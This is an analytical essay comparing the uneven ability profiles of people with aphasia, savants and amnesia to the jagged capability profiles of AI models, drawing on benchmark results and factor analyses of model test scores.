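Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, take the opposing view that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because people talk themselves through hard problems. They compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who didn't, all with damage to the left side of the brain. On Picture Arrangement, a test in which people arrange pictures into a story, the patients with aphasia earned an average of 34.8 per cent of the points and the others 60.8 per cent. On Picture Completion, which involves identifying what is missing from a drawing and requires less reasoning, the averages were 49.0 and 68.5 per cent. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury.

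The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The patients with aphasia had much larger injuries than the comparison group (136 cubic centimetres compared with 32), and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for such a difference. By the test's norms, only 5 of the 37 patients with aphasia were clearly impaired on Picture Arrangement, compared with 7 on Picture Completion. If losing language damaged reasoning in particular, one would expect more of them to be impaired on Picture Arrangement. The correlation between language comprehension and Picture Arrangement scores was 0.27, so differences in comprehension accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in those scores.

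But in an earlier study, Baldo and colleagues found that people with aphasia did especially badly on the Raven's items that require reasoning about relations, and less badly on those that only require completing a visual pattern. They also describe Chelsea, a woman born with severe hearing loss who had no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32, and who acquired only a limited amount afterwards. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but poorly on Raven's Matrices and Picture Arrangement.

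Arithmetic usually suffers as well. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* links worse aphasia after a stroke to worse exact number skills, but not to worse estimation of quantities. S.A., S.O. and P.R., whose exact arithmetic mostly survived, are therefore not typical patients.

The two sides are answering slightly different questions. One man who has lost his grammar and still gets full marks on a reasoning test shows that an adult can reason without grammar. His case doesn't show that most people with aphasia can, or that he could have learned to reason without ever having language. Varley and colleagues accept that language may help children acquire mathematics, and claim only that people can do mathematics without it once they have learned. Chelsea's difficulties are compatible with that claim, since she grew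 up without language, whereas S.A. lost his as an adult.

A larger survey suggests how often reasoning survives severe aphasia. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* (Marinelli, Spaccavento and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of nonverbal tests given to 189 patients, who fell into three groups. About 34 per cent did fairly well, averaging 93 per cent on memory and 61 per cent on reasoning and planning. Another 40 per cent kept much of their memory (82 per cent) but averaged only 20 per cent on reasoning and planning. The remaining 26 per cent did badly on everything, averaging 25 per cent on memory and 7 per cent on reasoning and planning.

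Severe aphasia sometimes leaves other mental abilities fairly intact, but more often it doesn't. Even the group that did best was weakest in reasoning and planning. That group also had more schooling than the others, which may have helped with the tests.

Brain damage can separate abilities that are more closely related than language and number. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review, describes a patient with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of words and facts, who had forgotten many arithmetic facts but was outstanding at Sudoku. Another patient, who had aphasia, could seldom recall arithmetic facts but was excellent at working them out from other facts.

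### How common are savants?

Most savants have an IQ between 50 and 70, according to *Savant Syndrome* (Treffert, 2013), a review by a psychiatrist who spent decades studying them. That is 2 to 3.3 standard deviations below average. But Treffert also mentions savants with an IQ of 125 or higher.

About half of all savants are autistic, and most estimates of how common savants are come from studies of autistic people. The estimates vary widely because studies define savants differently. The table's figures come from *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014), which gives its own result and those from studies by Rimland, by Bölte and Poustka, and by Howlin and colleagues.

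| Study | What counted as an outstanding skill | Share of autistic people |
|---|---|---|
| Rimland | Any special ability that parents reported in a postal survey | 9.8% of 540 |
| Bölte and Poustka | A current skill above the person's own general level and above their age group, reported by parents in an interview | 13% of 254 |
| Howlin and colleagues | A skill definitely above the person's own general level and above their age group, reported by parents in a questionnaire | 25.8% of 93 |
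| Howlin and colleagues | A score on part of an IQ test at least 1 standard deviation above the population average and 2 above the person's own | 26.4% of 87 |
| Meilleur and colleagues | The same interview as Bölte and Poustka, but with past skills included | 62.6% of 254 |

The last figure is nearly five times Bölte and Poustka's, although both teams used the same interview and scoring. Including past skills can't explain much of the difference, because only about 5 per cent of people had lost all of theirs. The samples differed, with an average IQ of 87 in Meilleur and colleagues' study and 73 in the other, and the parents or interviewers may have had different ideas of what counts as outstanding. A quarter is a reasonable middle estimate. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020) used a database in which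 parents had reported a savant skill in 712 of 2,744 autistic children, or 26 per cent. Such skills are far rarer outside autism. Treffert puts the rate at 1 in 1,400 among people with intellectual disabilities or other brain disorders.

Howlin and colleagues' test-based definition is the easiest to compare with ordinary unevenness. If an IQ test has 11 parts and every pair correlates at 0.5, fewer than 2 in 100 healthy people would have a score 2 standard deviations above their own average, and some of those would fail the other half of the definition. Among the autistic people Howlin and colleagues tested, 26 in 100 met both halves, so their profiles are more uneven than most people's.

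In a second study, Meilleur and colleagues found that 57.5 per cent of 43 autistic people had a peak in visual or auditory perception. However, a score only had to be 1 standard deviation above the person's IQ to count as a peak. Many healthy people have a gap of that size, so a peak by this criterion is not necessarily unusual.

The size of a savant's gap also depends on how one measures their general level. Among the autistic people in Meilleur and colleagues' main study who took a standard IQ test, the average score was 0.85 standard deviations below the population average. Among those who took Raven's Matrices, a test without words, it was 0.54 above. The difference is only approximate because the two groups overlapped but were not identical. Standard IQ tests rely heavily on language, which is difficult for many autistic people, so a skill far above someone's score on such a test might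 be much less surprising next to their score on a nonverbal one.

### Two savants

Leslie Lemke, who is blind and has an intellectual disability, is one of the best-known musical savants. According to Treffert, at 14 he heard Tchaikovsky's First Piano Concerto for the first time, as the theme of a television film, and played it back without a mistake. He later began to improvise. At a concert in 1989, a girl played him a children's tune called "Mississippi Hotdog". Lemke repeated it exactly, then played five minutes of variations, changing the pitch and tempo. By then researchers had compared his improvisations with those of a professional musician, after both men had listened to a piece by Grieg and one by Bartók. They found a high level of musical ability in both, and thought the two differed mainly in taste and personality.

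Nadia's skill took the opposite course. As a child she drew prolifically and realistically but had very little language. A school then gave her intensive help with speech, and she learned to produce sentences of two or three words. In the same years she began to draw like a much younger child, and for a time she used both styles, sometimes on the same sheet. Eventually she lost the ability to draw realistically. In middle age she lived in a care home and refused to draw at all. Treffert considers her an exception, because the other savants he has known kept their skills through education and often improved them.

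The gap can't be measured in standard deviations in either case, because no reference group has tried to play back a concerto after one hearing. The same is true of many savant skills, because most people have never attempted them.

### Are savants better than trained experts?

Treffert distinguishes three levels of savant skill. People with *splinter skills* memorise things like number plates, train timetables or sports results. *Talented* savants have a musical, artistic or other ability that stands out from their own limitations and from what their peers can do. *Prodigious* savants, who are extremely rare, have a skill that would make anyone a prodigy. Treffert concedes that the scale is subjective.

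Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018) set a lower threshold for "prodigious" in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, using the word for any skill beyond those of the general population. They recruited 44 autistic adults who judged themselves to have such a skill. But this threshold is low for a skill that hardly anyone practises, and both S.F. and any competent violinist far exceed it.

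Comparisons with trained people are rare, and the best ones concern music. In a 1987 study that Treffert describes, five musical savants with an average IQ of 59, or 2.7 standard deviations below the population average, did better on tests of musical inventiveness than six children without disabilities. The children had about two years of musical training but no lessons in composing or improvising, so the savants outperformed beginners. Lemke faced a much harder comparison, with a professional, and did about as well.

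There is less reason to think that savants surpass experts in memory and calendar calculation. Hughes and colleagues point out that people who memorise thousands of digits of pi for competitions rely on techniques and long practice. Many savants also practise a great deal. S.F. took less than two years to outdo two famous memory experts at recalling a table of 50 digits. Anyone can learn to calculate weekdays with some effort, and Hughes and colleagues taught the method to adults with and without autism in a series of tutorials. Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist who draws detailed cityscapes from memory, may be beyond what training can achieve, but nobody seems to have tested this by giving a group of ordinary artists equivalent practice.

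Splinter skills and many of the skills parents report stand out mainly in comparison with the person's own general ability. A few savants match professionals, but there is little evidence that any surpass people who have practised the same skill for as long.

### The shape of extreme profiles

Most people with these extreme profiles either have one or a few exceptional abilities, like S.F. and the savants, or have lost one major ability and kept many of the others, like S.A. S.F.'s other abilities are ordinary, while the savants' are usually low. A few people fit both descriptions. Treffert describes 12 patients with dementia who developed exceptional artistic or musical skills as the disease advanced, and an eight-year-old boy who became a calendar calculator after surgeons removed the left half of his brain.

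The peaks are narrow and tend to fall in the same few areas. Savant skills are mostly in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial tasks, usually with an exceptional memory for the material. Having more than one is common, at least if the skills are defined broadly. In Meilleur and colleagues' study, 72 per cent of the autistic people who had a special skill had several. But a child who reads early, remembers timetables and does jigsaws well is far from being an expert in many unrelated fields, and none of the people described here had expertise that broad.

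Losses are less selective than the famous cases suggest. Researchers publish detailed studies of single patients because those patients' abilities are unusually uneven, and a man who can divide but can't follow a simple sentence is more informative than one who can do neither. Marinelli and colleagues tested the patients with severe aphasia who came to one Italian rehabilitation unit over about five years, without selecting for uneven abilities. In roughly two thirds of the patients, the damage went well beyond language.

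## Are the gaps in AI abilities deeper than any person's?

People who think AI's gaps are deeper than any person's can point out that AI systems get some of their best results in research mathematics but have done worst on abilities that almost every adult has, such as remembering what happened yesterday.

### Peaks in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems. In 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 problems (13 per cent), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the test can measure almost no further improvement.

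The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI formulated the whole result in Lean.

The Riemann proof is a peak for a mathematician and an AI system together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting in an easier setting and moving to one where combining two ideas looked possible, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude had tried to resolve the hypothesis a few months earlier and failed, although Anthropic reports that the attempt led to a different new result. The FrontierMath score is the model's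 own, and probably no single mathematician could match it, because the problems come from many specialities.

### Valleys in basic abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two models on ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a well-educated adult who was highly proficient in all of them would score 100.

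| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

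Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither could reliably learn something from one day's conversation and use it the next. One sample task is to summarise the end of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. For retrieval, both models got none of the 4 points for accuracy because they often made up facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

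From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total score doubled, but the gap between the best and worst abilities grew from 8 points to 10, the largest the scale allows. Users may not notice the missing memory because they can paste a whole project into the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

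The strongest argument that AI has uniquely deep gaps is that people's advanced skills depend on basic ones. A mathematician who spends months on a problem has to remember which approaches failed last week, and nobody could become a mathematician without remembering what they learned. This also holds for savants, who usually have an exceptional memory for the material of their skill. A system that does outstanding mathematics but can't remember what it did yesterday would have an advanced skill without the memory that people seem to need to develop it.

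### Does any one system have both?

The peaks come from 2026 models, but the valleys come from GPT-5, a 2025 model. GPT-5 scored zero on memory, but even GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, could solve only 13 per cent of Tier 4. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published that November, used the same scores. Some of the valleys have probably become shallower since GPT-5. For example, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

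The scale is also too short to measure a peak. GPT-5 scored 10 in mathematics, and a Fields Medal winner couldn't score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a sample of people, so there is no way to convert the points into standard deviations. They also accept that other graders might give different scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions whether a simple average is the right way to combine the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired.

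Some people would score zero in the same places. GPT-4 scored zero for visual processing because it couldn't take in images, and so would a person born blind. The zero for memory also has a human counterpart. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison (known to researchers as H.M.) could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet his intelligence remained above average. Most of what he knew dated from before the operation, much as a model's knowledge dates from its training. A mathematician with the same injury might keep much of their mathematics. People may need to form new memories to acquire expertise, but they can still have that expertise after losing the ability to form them.

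A rough calculation, using guesses as inputs, puts the gap between a model's mathematical ability and its memory fairly close to the gap in a savant's abilities. We can't measure how many standard deviations above average a new proof is, but we can use ranks in place of scores. On a normal curve, the best of 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, so a model that beat everyone at mathematics would score at least that. If about 1 adult in 1,000 stores memories as poorly as GPT-5, the model's memory score would be −3.1, and its gap would be about 9.4. A savant with an IQ of 50 and a musical gift found in one person in a million would have a gap of about 8.1. Measured in raw scores instead of ranks, the gaps of S.F., who learned to recall 80 digits, and of the two men with aphasia are several times larger than the model's or the savant's.

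### What AwarenessBench measured

A more direct comparison seems to favour the view that AI is more uneven. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models and 36 people on four kinds of awareness: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. In one task, the test-taker answers a question and then judges whether they really know how to solve it. The people were 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers, who answered a subset of 153 questions.

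Li and colleagues report an average score range of 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 for the people, and conclude that human performance is "tightly clustered" while the models are dispersed. But the two figures measure different things. The model figure is the difference between the best and worst of 18 individual models, averaged across the tasks, whereas the human figure is the difference between the best and worst of three group averages. Li and colleagues used group averages to "reduce individual-level variance", but a comparison with individual models would need that variance.

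The effect of averaging is large. Suppose that individual scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the three groups are equally able. The expected ranges are then

$$\text{three averages of 12 people: } 1.69 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.49\sigma \qquad \text{18 individuals: } 3.64\sigma$$

The second is about 7.4 times the first, so if people varied as much as models do, this method would make the models' range look about seven times as wide as the human range. The reported range is only 4.8 times as wide. That doesn't prove that people vary more than models, because real differences between the groups would also widen the human range, and the engineers did tend to score highest. But the figures give no reason to think that people vary less.

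The models also varied widely in strength, from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5 Thinking. Some of the spread in their combined results probably reflects these differences between models, so it may not describe the strongest ones.

Li and colleagues further narrowed the human range by fixing the human score at 100 for recognising one's own writing and for recognising misuse, because people did so well at both in a pilot study. The three groups therefore can't differ on these tasks. If the average of 9.44 covers all 13 tasks in the comparison, leaving out those two would raise it to about 11.2.

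Even a perfect version of this comparison would not measure jaggedness, because it measures how much models differ from each other, not how much one model's scores vary across tasks. Eighteen models that each scored the same on every task would produce a range of 45 if the weakest scored 40 and the strongest scored 85. Three groups of people with very uneven profiles would produce a range of 0 if their profiles were identical.

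In the same study, the weakest human group beat the median model by 18.1 per cent on metacognition and 50.6 per cent on self-awareness, while the median model beat the best human group by 26.9 per cent on social awareness and 8.7 per cent on situational awareness. If these figures are right, a typical model is uneven by human standards. However, Li and colleagues also state that the median model beat people on only one of the 13 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of 26.9 per cent across a whole category. The self-awareness result is also doubtful, because people were given only two of the four self-awareness tasks, and everyone automatically got 100 on one of those.

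### Unevenness within one system

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, examined individual profiles. They compare their method to measuring how high an athlete can jump. Knowing that someone cleared 85 per cent of their jumps is of little use without knowing how high the bar was. They therefore had a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how much each test question demands of 18 capabilities, such as working memory. They then estimated the level of demand at which each AI system starts to fail.

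Across the six systems tested, scores differed more between capabilities than between model families. This is evidence that abilities are uneven within systems and that rival systems share the pattern.

Level 1 on the scale is meant to be a demand that most adults could meet, and level 5 one that only a small minority could. But Prunty and colleagues set these levels by judgement, without testing anyone, so their results can't show whether the systems are more uneven than the most uneven people. Burnell and colleagues' proposal would allow that comparison, but so far they have illustrated it only with hypothetical systems.

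### Does the yardstick decide the result?

All these comparisons take people as the standard, and critics argue that this is why AI looks uneven. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face, but hardly anyone can multiply two five-digit numbers in their head, which a calculator does instantly. An engineer who knew only calculators would find it strange that a brain can recognise faces but fails at this multiplication.

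The roboticist Hans Moravec described the same mismatch, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. Computers need relatively little computation for reasoning that people find difficult, and far more for the perception and movement that people find easy. The usual explanation is evolutionary. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that the skills that come most naturally to people are the ones that mattered most for survival, which are not necessarily the simplest.

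If so, people's sense of which tasks are basic reflects their own history. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* imagines how people would look to a bat as they walk into walls in the dark. Morris and colleagues accept the general point when they call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric".

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that two leading AI researchers argued publicly about a closely related question in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is an illusion. For example, he said people "suck" at chess because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

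Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system is one whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, the human brain and the large models behind today's AI come close to this. On chess, he found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

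In a paper replying to Hassabis, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that even if the brain could in theory learn anything, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues even say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with the best computers.

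On unevenness, LeCun's side has the more relevant argument. An ability profile records what someone can do now, and two systems that could both learn anything in theory might have completely different profiles. But Goldfeder and colleagues overstate their case when they say that Carlsen is not "objectively" good at chess. They compare him with chess programs instead of human players, and neither reference group is more objective. The only standard independent of both would be perfect play, which nobody knows.

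Changing the reference group affects how uneven people and AI systems look, but it can't turn an AI profile into a human one, because standardising a score only shifts and stretches the scale for that task. If a chart plots people's mathematical skill against their memory, and an AI system's dot lies outside the human cluster, rescaling the axes won't move it inside. Measured against AI systems, people would look jagged, but most of them would be jagged in much the same way. The yardstick objection is a good answer to the claim that AI is jagged and people are smooth, but it doesn't answer the claim that no person has a profile like an AI system's.

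The choice of tasks matters more. A test of long multiplication, translation between a hundred languages and reciting encyclopedias would put nearly every person at the bottom on every task and miss every weakness in the table above. A test of walking, catching and recognising faces would have the opposite effect. No neutral list of all possible tasks exists, so anyone describing how deep a system's gaps are has to specify the tasks.

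For practical purposes, we can look for gaps in the abilities that jobs require. Employers usually test applicants for the skills that vary between them and take the rest for granted. Prunty and colleagues point out that this is reasonable when all the applicants are adult humans, who share basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate. An AI system may lack one of these, and nobody may find out until a task depends on it. When Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields what their work requires, their answers shared a common core of capabilities. People designed these jobs for other people, so a missing human ability is likely to cause trouble, even if it counts as a gap only by human standards.

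This reply justifies measuring AI against people where AI takes over human work, but it is much weaker for tasks that people never did or never did well. Goldfeder and colleagues think developers should aim for superhuman skill at particular tasks and fast learning of new ones, instead of trying to match people at everything. By that standard, a chess program doesn't need to be able to remember past conversations.

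### The shape of the gaps

Two ability profiles can have equally deep gaps but very different shapes. A leading language model scores high across large areas with gaps inside them, whereas a typical savant has one or a few strong abilities and a low general level. This makes it misleading for The Algorithmic Bridge to compare using a leading model to dealing with "an alien savant".

Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI systems know more languages than any person and are at expert level in programming tasks that take several hours and in answering mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. Many people have reached expert level in one of these fields, and a few in two or three, but nobody has done so in all the sciences while also speaking a hundred languages.

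The gaps are often small and in unexpected places. Hendrycks and colleagues divide their ten abilities into 47 narrower ones. GPT-5 got full marks on 21 of these, zero on 18 and part marks on the other 8. The scoring exaggerates the contrast, because 17 of the 47 were worth a single point. Seven of the zeros were for speed on tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer. Among the 30 abilities worth more than one point, GPT-5 got full marks on 16, part marks on 8 and zero on 6.

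Some of the gaps are in abilities closely related to strengths. In auditory processing, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, which includes judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. It also got no marks for keeping a rhythm or telling which of two notes is higher. In reasoning about unfamiliar problems, it got full marks for deduction and planning but none for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses.

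Many of these gaps would not be remarkable in a person. Tone-deaf people follow speech without trouble but can't tell which of two notes is higher, and patients like Molaison can hold an intelligent conversation that they will not remember. The closest human match to a leading model is therefore someone who has lost particular abilities and kept the rest, like S.A., the man with aphasia who could still calculate and reason. A closer match would also have been an expert in dozens of fields before the injury. No such person is on record, mainly because nobody has ever been an expert in so many fields.

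## Do AI abilities rise and fall together as human abilities do?

According to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, the average correlation between two mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. Researchers who have studied large groups of AI models in the way psychologists study people have found that the models' scores correlate even more strongly, although Mitchell's view that one skill is a poor guide to similar skills in AI might suggest weaker correlations.

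### The general factor in models

The method treats each model as one test-taker. Researchers collect many models' scores on the same tests, correlate every pair of tests, and look for the single factor that best reproduces those correlations. Each test's correlation with that factor is its *loading*. Squaring the loading gives the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, and averaging the squares gives the share for the whole set of tests.

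In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor, which accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They had expected four narrower factors, but that structure didn't fit the data.

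A later analysis of 156 models on 10 harder tests put the general factor's share at 75 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that every test had a loading above 0.76 on that factor, although the tasks ranged from graduate-level science questions to work in a computer terminal.

The highest figure comes from the smallest sample. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one dimension accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests. This figure is a little inflated because it comes from principal component analysis, which also counts some of the variance that is specific to each test. If every pair of $K$ tests correlates at $r$, the two methods give

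$$\text{factor share} = r \qquad\qquad \text{component share} = r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

If five tests all correlated with each other at 0.5, as tests of people do, the first principal component would account for 60 per cent of the variance and the common factor for 50 per cent.

In a newer study, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 entries from a July 2026 public leaderboard that had scores on all 12 tests. Some entries were the same model with different reasoning settings. The table compares the results. Zhu's average is a rank correlation, and the averages marked "about" are calculated from the published shares and loadings.

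| | Test-takers | Tests | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Many samples | Varied | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% (factor) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 0.73 | 66% (factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | about 0.75 | 75% (factor) |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | about 0.87 | 90% (component) |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 | 0.79 | 79% (component) |

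Zhu also tested how well a model's scores on some tests predict its score on another. Four of the 12 tests imitate paid work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. For these four taken together, a model's average on the 11 tests other than the one being predicted accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in scores. Across models, then, skill at some tasks predicts skill at others well.

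### Why the correlations are so high

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which raises the correlations between scores on different tests. Scores from children aged 4 to 16 would also correlate very highly, because the oldest children would beat the youngest at both vocabulary and arithmetic. Psychologists avoid this by comparing people with others of their own age.

If release date accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each of two tests, they will correlate at 0.6 even if they have nothing else in common. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the test. After Krakauer removed this trend, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and the average correlation was 0.71. When Zhu corrected for release date, the main factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from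 75 to 60 per cent, but the estimate is uncertain, and the true drop could be zero or more than 30 points.

Model size has a similar effect. According to Zhu, when Kearns (2026) corrected for size on another leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is within the human range. However, such corrections may remove too much, because newer and larger models really are more capable.

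Changes in scores over time also help show whether models' abilities develop together, as a child's do. Scores rose on every test Krakauer examined, but they rose faster on competition mathematics, by 34 percentage points a year, than on a general-knowledge test, where they rose by 9.

Models also resemble each other because developers train them on much of the same internet text and work to improve their results on the same well-known tests. Krakauer points out that psychological testing has no equivalent. Some of the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac studied are probably still adaptations of the same few originals, although the two researchers' larger samples gave similar results.

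The tests are alike too. Ilić and Gignac's three sets of specialist-knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test counted three times. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, memory span or speed. But similarity can't fully explain such high correlations, since the verbal parts of a standard IQ test are also alike and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

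Another part of the difference comes from measurement error, which lowers correlations. AI tests tend to have less of it because they often have hundreds or thousands of questions and models don't get tired. The typical reliability of Ilić and Gignac's tests was 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.88 for the parts of a human IQ test. Correcting for this would raise a human correlation of 0.475 to between 0.54 and 0.63, still below the models' 0.73.

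Broader tests give lower figures. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 tests of the visual and spatial skills that robots need. The average correlation was 0.49, and the first component accounted for 55 per cent of the variance. Both figures are close to those for people, though a human battery of only visual and spatial tests would probably show higher correlations than a varied one. General ability still mattered, since the models' ranking on this component almost matched their ranking on nine other tests.

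Haznitrama and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.09, between ten models' scores on a picture-based version of Raven's Matrices and their average on standard AI tests. With so few models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

The *ADELE technical blog* objects more generally that factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people. Without one, the number of factors depends partly on which tests are available. For example, Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three factors in a 2023 study of 29 models, with an average correlation of 0.56.

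### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

Krakauer argues that models' abilities have become less closely linked as developers have begun to specialise. On a set of four tests, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The figure was 80 per cent for seven models from the next six months and 64 per cent for four models released after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

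Four models are too few to support the last figure. Even random scores for four models on four tests would put roughly 60 per cent of the variance on the first component, because so few points tend to line up by chance. Krakauer accepts that the sample from this period is too small for a statistical test. The earlier drop, from 92 to 80 per cent, could also be due to chance. Old tests may also have contributed, because when all models score close to full marks, the differences between them are mostly noise.

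Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against each other once the general component is removed. On the set of five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the calculation would produce an average of about −0.25 even without any real trade-offs. All five tests count about equally towards the general component, so what remains of a model's five scores has to add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test requires a negative one elsewhere. Two of the positive correlations are more informative. The two hardest tests, in mathematics and science, still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53.

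There is some other evidence of specialisation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a single capability score. The score predicts most test results well, but they note that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses much of the same data, the first component captured about half the variance. A weaker second component distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Claude, so the component was named "Claudiness".

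Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once. Or they may have many unrelated abilities, which rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for separate work on each. Either would produce a strong general factor, so finding one doesn't show whether AI and human abilities are linked for the same reason.

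### Correlated models can all be jagged

Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a set of visual puzzles. Suppose people average 60 points in mathematics and 85 on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 15 on each. All the numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Visual puzzles | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Gap in points | 50 | 50 | 50 |
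| z-scores compared with the three models | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | +1 and +1 |
| z-scores compared with people | 0 and −5 | +1 and −4 | +2 and −3 |

If one model is better than another at mathematics, it is better at the puzzles by the same amount, so the two tests correlate perfectly and a single factor would account for all the variance. Yet every model's scores on the two tests are 50 points apart, which is five standard deviations by human standards.

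The gap disappears from the analysis because a correlation compares each score with the average of the group. Model $i$'s score on task $j$, standardised against people, has two parts:

$$z_{ij} = m_j + d_{ij}$$

Here $m_j$ is the models' average score on task $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is how far model $i$ is from that average. Correlations between tasks depend only on $d_{ij}$. If every model is poor at visual puzzles, $m_j$ is very low for that task, but this doesn't affect the correlations.

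For people, $m_j$ is zero on every task, so strong correlations make their profiles flatter. For models, strong correlations show only that most profiles have a similar shape, and that shape may be very uneven. This fits Prunty and colleagues' finding that scores differed more between capabilities than between model families.

A population with a strong general factor can also include individuals with very uneven abilities. Suppose that general ability and musical skill correlate at 0.50 among 1,000 people. Adding one savant who is 2.7 standard deviations below average in general ability and 4 above average in music would lower the correlation only to 0.48.

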